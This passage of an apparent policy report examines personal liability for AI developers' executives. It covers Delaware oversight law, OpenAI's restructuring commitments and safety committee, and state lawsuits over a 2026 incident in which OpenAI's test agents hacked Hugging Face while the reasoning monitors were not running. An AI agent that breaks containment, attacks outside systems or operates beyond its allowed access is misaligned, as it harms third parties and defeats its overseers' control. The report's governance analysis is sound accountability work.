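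In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the plaintiff got further. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

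Preventing dangerous model behaviour is as central to a frontier developer's business as hygiene is to an ice cream maker's. But in 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had compromised, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company itself broke the law. The same reasoning may protect AI developers' directors, because legislatures have passed so few safety rules that apply to their companies.

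When a bank fails, the FDIC takes over its legal claims. In January 2025 it sued 17 former officers and directors of Silicon Valley Bank for gross negligence, which is easier to prove than bad faith. It alleges that they let the bank breach its risk limits, remove hedges, and pay its parent company a $294 million dividend a few months before it failed. No judgment or settlement had turned up by early December 2026. The defendants can argue that the failure had many causes. *Lessons from Silicon Valley Bank and the 2023 Banking Crisis* (McClane, 2025) lists five, including light regulation.

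| Mechanism | What it requires | Who can use it | When it bites | Evidence that it changes conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Reasonable steps in a named area | Regulators | Approval before the job starts; penalties after a breach | Firms say it does; few cases |
| Signed certification | An honest statement about reports and controls | Securities regulator and prosecutors | Every quarter | Some, but manipulation partly moved elsewhere |
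| Deferred pay and clawback | Giving up pay after a set event | The company, often because a regulator requires it | After the event | Some, with the same side effect |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | A good-faith effort to monitor central risks | Shareholders | After a large loss | Large settlements; effect on conduct unclear |
| FDIC suits | No gross negligence | The FDIC | After the bank fails | Little direct evidence |

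The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the best model for an AI supervisor because it sets out in advance what each senior executive is responsible for. Lawsuits come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and requiring executives to sign off on reports or clawing back their pay is more useful once those responsibilities are clear.

### What AI laws ask of individuals

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union place their safety duties on companies rather than named executives. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

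New York could add something similar. Its Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already requires each firm covered by its cybersecurity rules to have its chief executive and security chief sign an annual statement about compliance. A developer might object that the RAISE Act does not authorise this for AI, so an explicit power to require it would be safer.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

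OpenAI has agreed to unusually detailed duties for its directors. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that its nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) list largely the same commitments.

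The right-hand column relies mostly on Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a compliance review by critics of the restructuring.

| Condition | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter; how directors apply it is unknown |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions | The contract that grants this right is not public |
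| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, was still chair in September 2026 |
| Within a year, a second nonprofit director must also stay off the company's board | Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 |
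| Senior company staff are available to meet California's officials every quarter | Nothing about the meetings is public |

On paper, the committee can halt a release. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter would not say in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. The two requests for delay became public only when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI the following May. He added that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more information.

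Christiano's appointment seems to meet the condition about a second director. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also sits on the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in 2025, but Delaware's text has no such restriction.

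When the terms came out, experts told CalMatters that the for-profit company could still end up in charge in several ways (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). One is through a lack of oversight staff. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

### How the conditions were used after July 2026

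The Hugging Face attack tested these arrangements. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier problems.

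After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. This is the only documented use of the committee in response to the attack. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about risk "may be" overseen by the committee. That sounds weaker than the approval right obtained by the attorneys general. They could clarify this by asking for a list of the decisions the committee approved in 2026.

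State attorneys general have mostly used other powers. In August, a group of them told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). California subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware had done the same by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

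California's lawsuit of 16 November names OpenAI's nonprofit and its company as defendants, but no executive. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

Neither of the state's claims is for breach of the memorandum, although the memorandum lets the parties take disputes to the same San Francisco court. The state may have found the memorandum hard to use. It mostly describes who holds which power, so to prove a breach the state would need to know what the directors heard and considered.

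### When a false safety claim is deception

A company that never promised to monitor its tests may still be negligent, but it has not deceived anyone about its monitoring. Under federal consumer law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, whereas investors who sue for securities fraud must prove intent or recklessness. California's SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

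A vague claim is hard to challenge under any of these laws. According to McClane, Silicon Valley Bank described itself as "well positioned with a strong balance sheet" seven weeks before it failed. A court might well treat that as ordinary corporate optimism. An AI developer that says "our monitors ran on every test" takes a much greater legal risk, because someone can check the claim.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI says the company assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If the state can show that the assurances covered those tests, this admission is strong evidence that the assurances were false.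 OpenAI might reply that it was describing its general practice, or that other controls were running.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The state has also asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would matter much more.

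Executives can be liable too, generally if they took part in the deception, or knew of it and could have stopped it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and asked the court to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman and the company disregarded experts' warnings while falsely assuring users that the product was safe.

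An earlier case shows how uncertain such claims are. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security, partly over statements on the company's website that its internal documents allegedly contradicted. A judge let that part of the case continue and dismissed most of the rest, but the commission dropped the whole case in 2025.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September 2026, but no FTC complaint against any of them had turned up by early December.

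### One page that says who answers for what

A supervisor could ask every developer for a page like the one below, even if no law requires it. The company and people in it are invented.

| Responsibility | Who answers | Reasonable steps include |
|---|---|---|
| Starting, continuing or stopping a training run or test | Anna Lind, head of research | Stopping within two hours of a serious warning, or writing down why not |
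| Containing and monitoring AI agents | Omar Reyes, head of security | Testing the barriers and the monitoring before each run |
| Receiving and grading warnings | Mei Tan, head of safety | Grading each one within 12 hours and sending serious ones to Lind and Adeyemi |
| Telling regulators and anyone harmed | Paul Novak, general counsel | Deciding within a day of a serious warning whether to report it |
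| Providing staff and money for all of the above | Clara Voss, chief executive | Answering requests in writing within a week |
| Checking that the arrangement works | Ruth Adeyemi, chair of the board's safety committee | Reading every overridden warning |

Each row has only one name, and a named deputy covers absences. Anyone who overrides a warning gives a signed reason and is accountable for the result. The developer sends the supervisor an updated copy whenever a responsibility passes to someone else.

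Suppose an engineer notices on Monday morning that agents in a test are contacting an outside server. Tan rates the warning as serious that afternoon and recommends stopping the test. Lind writes that the traffic "looks like software updates" and lets the test run until Wednesday. The agents break into another company on Tuesday night.

Lind answers for the decision to continue, and the supervisor would ask what she did to check her explanation. She has a reasonable defence if she asked a network specialist who wrongly confirmed it, but not if she guessed. Tan did her job, but Reyes has to explain separately why the barriers failed to contain the agents.

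If Tan had instead left the warning unread until Wednesday, she would be the one to answer for the delay. But if she had asked in April for a second person to read warnings and Voss had refused, Voss would have to justify the refusal. If OpenAI had provided a page like this, a supervisor would have known whom to interview first about the advice of 27 June.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes keeping a similar record of each important decision, including the name of anyone who overrode a warning. A public summary would omit objectors' names so that junior staff could object safely. The paper also warns against making one person answer for an institution's whole failure. If Lind's team was running 40 tests with enough staff for ten, fining her would do little to fix the understaffing.

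### Three objections to personal liability

The risk of being held personally liable seems to make directors more expensive and change who serves, without preventing companies from filling their boards. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed American companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that boards grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that directors' pay and insurance costs rose and fewer serving executives joined. These effects could be stronger in AI, where few people have the expertise, though Christiano did join OpenAI's board while several states were investigating it.

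Another objection is that executives will produce records to protect themselves instead of taking more care. The British plan to halve the regime's burden suggests that the paperwork has been excessive, although it doesn't show that care declined. A supervisor can check whether people recorded objections before or after the decision. It should also judge executives by how they decided, not only by what happened. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals avoided sicker patients. A head of safety who is blamed for every alarming result might similarly avoid the most revealing tests.

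The objection about candour is the most serious. An executive, like a company, weighs what she would lose by reporting against the chance of being caught. If reporting an incident would cost her a $3 million bonus, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would otherwise be discovered, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $30 million to change her mind. Few people could pay that, though a career ban might deter them as much.

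It makes more sense to reduce what executives lose by reporting problems and reserve personal penalties for suppressing information. There are precedents for such penalties. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the writer of an anonymous letter. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of concealing a data breach from the FTC. At the invented developer, Tan should keep her bonus if she reports a serious warning on Monday, even if the report stops a launch, and lose it if she hides one.
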